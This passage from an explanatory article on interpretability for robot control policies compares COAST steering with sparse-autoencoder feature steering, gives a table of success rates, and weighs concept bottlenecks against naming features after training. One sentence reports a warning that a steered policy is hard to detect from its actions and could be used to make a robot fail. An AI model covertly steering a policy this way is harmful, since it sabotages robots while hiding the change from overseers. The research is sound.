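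$$\frac{1}{\frac1a+\frac1{1-b}-1}$$

This is 0.82 when $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1, but only 0.10 when both are 0.9. While the robot works, the method weakens the directions with low combined weights.

The table compares this with steering through features from a sparse autoencoder. It gives average success rates for the version of COAST that uses the same weights throughout an attempt.

| Policy | Tasks | No steering | Sparse features | COAST |
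|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 43% | 60% | 76% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa | 40% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa | 59% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy | RoboCasa | 32% | 42% | 45% |

The gap is widest on LIBERO-10, a set of long household tasks. There the researchers used a partly trained version of π0.5 because the fully trained one seldom failed. The fully trained versions of GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy failed often enough that this wasn't necessary.

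These results weaken the case for using names to improve performance. But COAST doesn't show what the chosen directions represent, and a user who wants the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop would have to supply examples of success and failure at that task too. Miao and colleagues also warn that a steered policy is hard to distinguish from an unmodified one by its actions alone, and that someone could use the same method to make a robot fail.

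### Guarantees, cost and coverage

A strict bottleneck gives a stronger guarantee than naming features afterwards, because all information must pass through the labelled units to reach the action. A designer still has to test whether those units match their labels. When features are named afterwards, unnamed features may influence an action even if a named feature is accurately labelled and the policy acts on it. The set of named features also depends somewhat on chance, since two autoencoders fitted to OpenVLA from different starting points shared 81–83% of their features.

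Naming an agent's representations after training is usually less work for its designer, who can use an existing model without risking its performance. If the vocabulary is unsuitable, someone can redo the naming without retraining the agent, whereas changing a bottleneck's concepts normally requires more training. The human effort varies, however. Häon and colleagues mainly needed people to read lists of words, while Ahmed and colleagues needed to know which concepts were true in each recorded frame. A simulator could supply that information, but on a physical robot they got it from joint sensors and from software that located objects in the camera images.

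The two approaches can also be combined. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary bird classifier without explicitly training any of its units to predict a concept. During training, the method overwrote 22 chosen units with the true values of 22 concepts and penalised wrong answers. The units came to track those concepts moderately well, with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the classifier's answers. The network could still use its other units freely, but the method required concept labels for the training images.

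The two approaches cover different features, so they suit different purposes. A bottleneck excludes whatever its designer left out, so it would be a poor way to look for unknown chess strategies. Naming features after training can uncover ones that nobody planned, as with AlphaZero, but only if the researcher does not restrict the search to a list written in advance. This method is also limited to features the agent has already learned. If nothing in a robot's training depended on the distance between the mug and the laptop, the robot may have no feature for that distance, and someone will have to teach it one.
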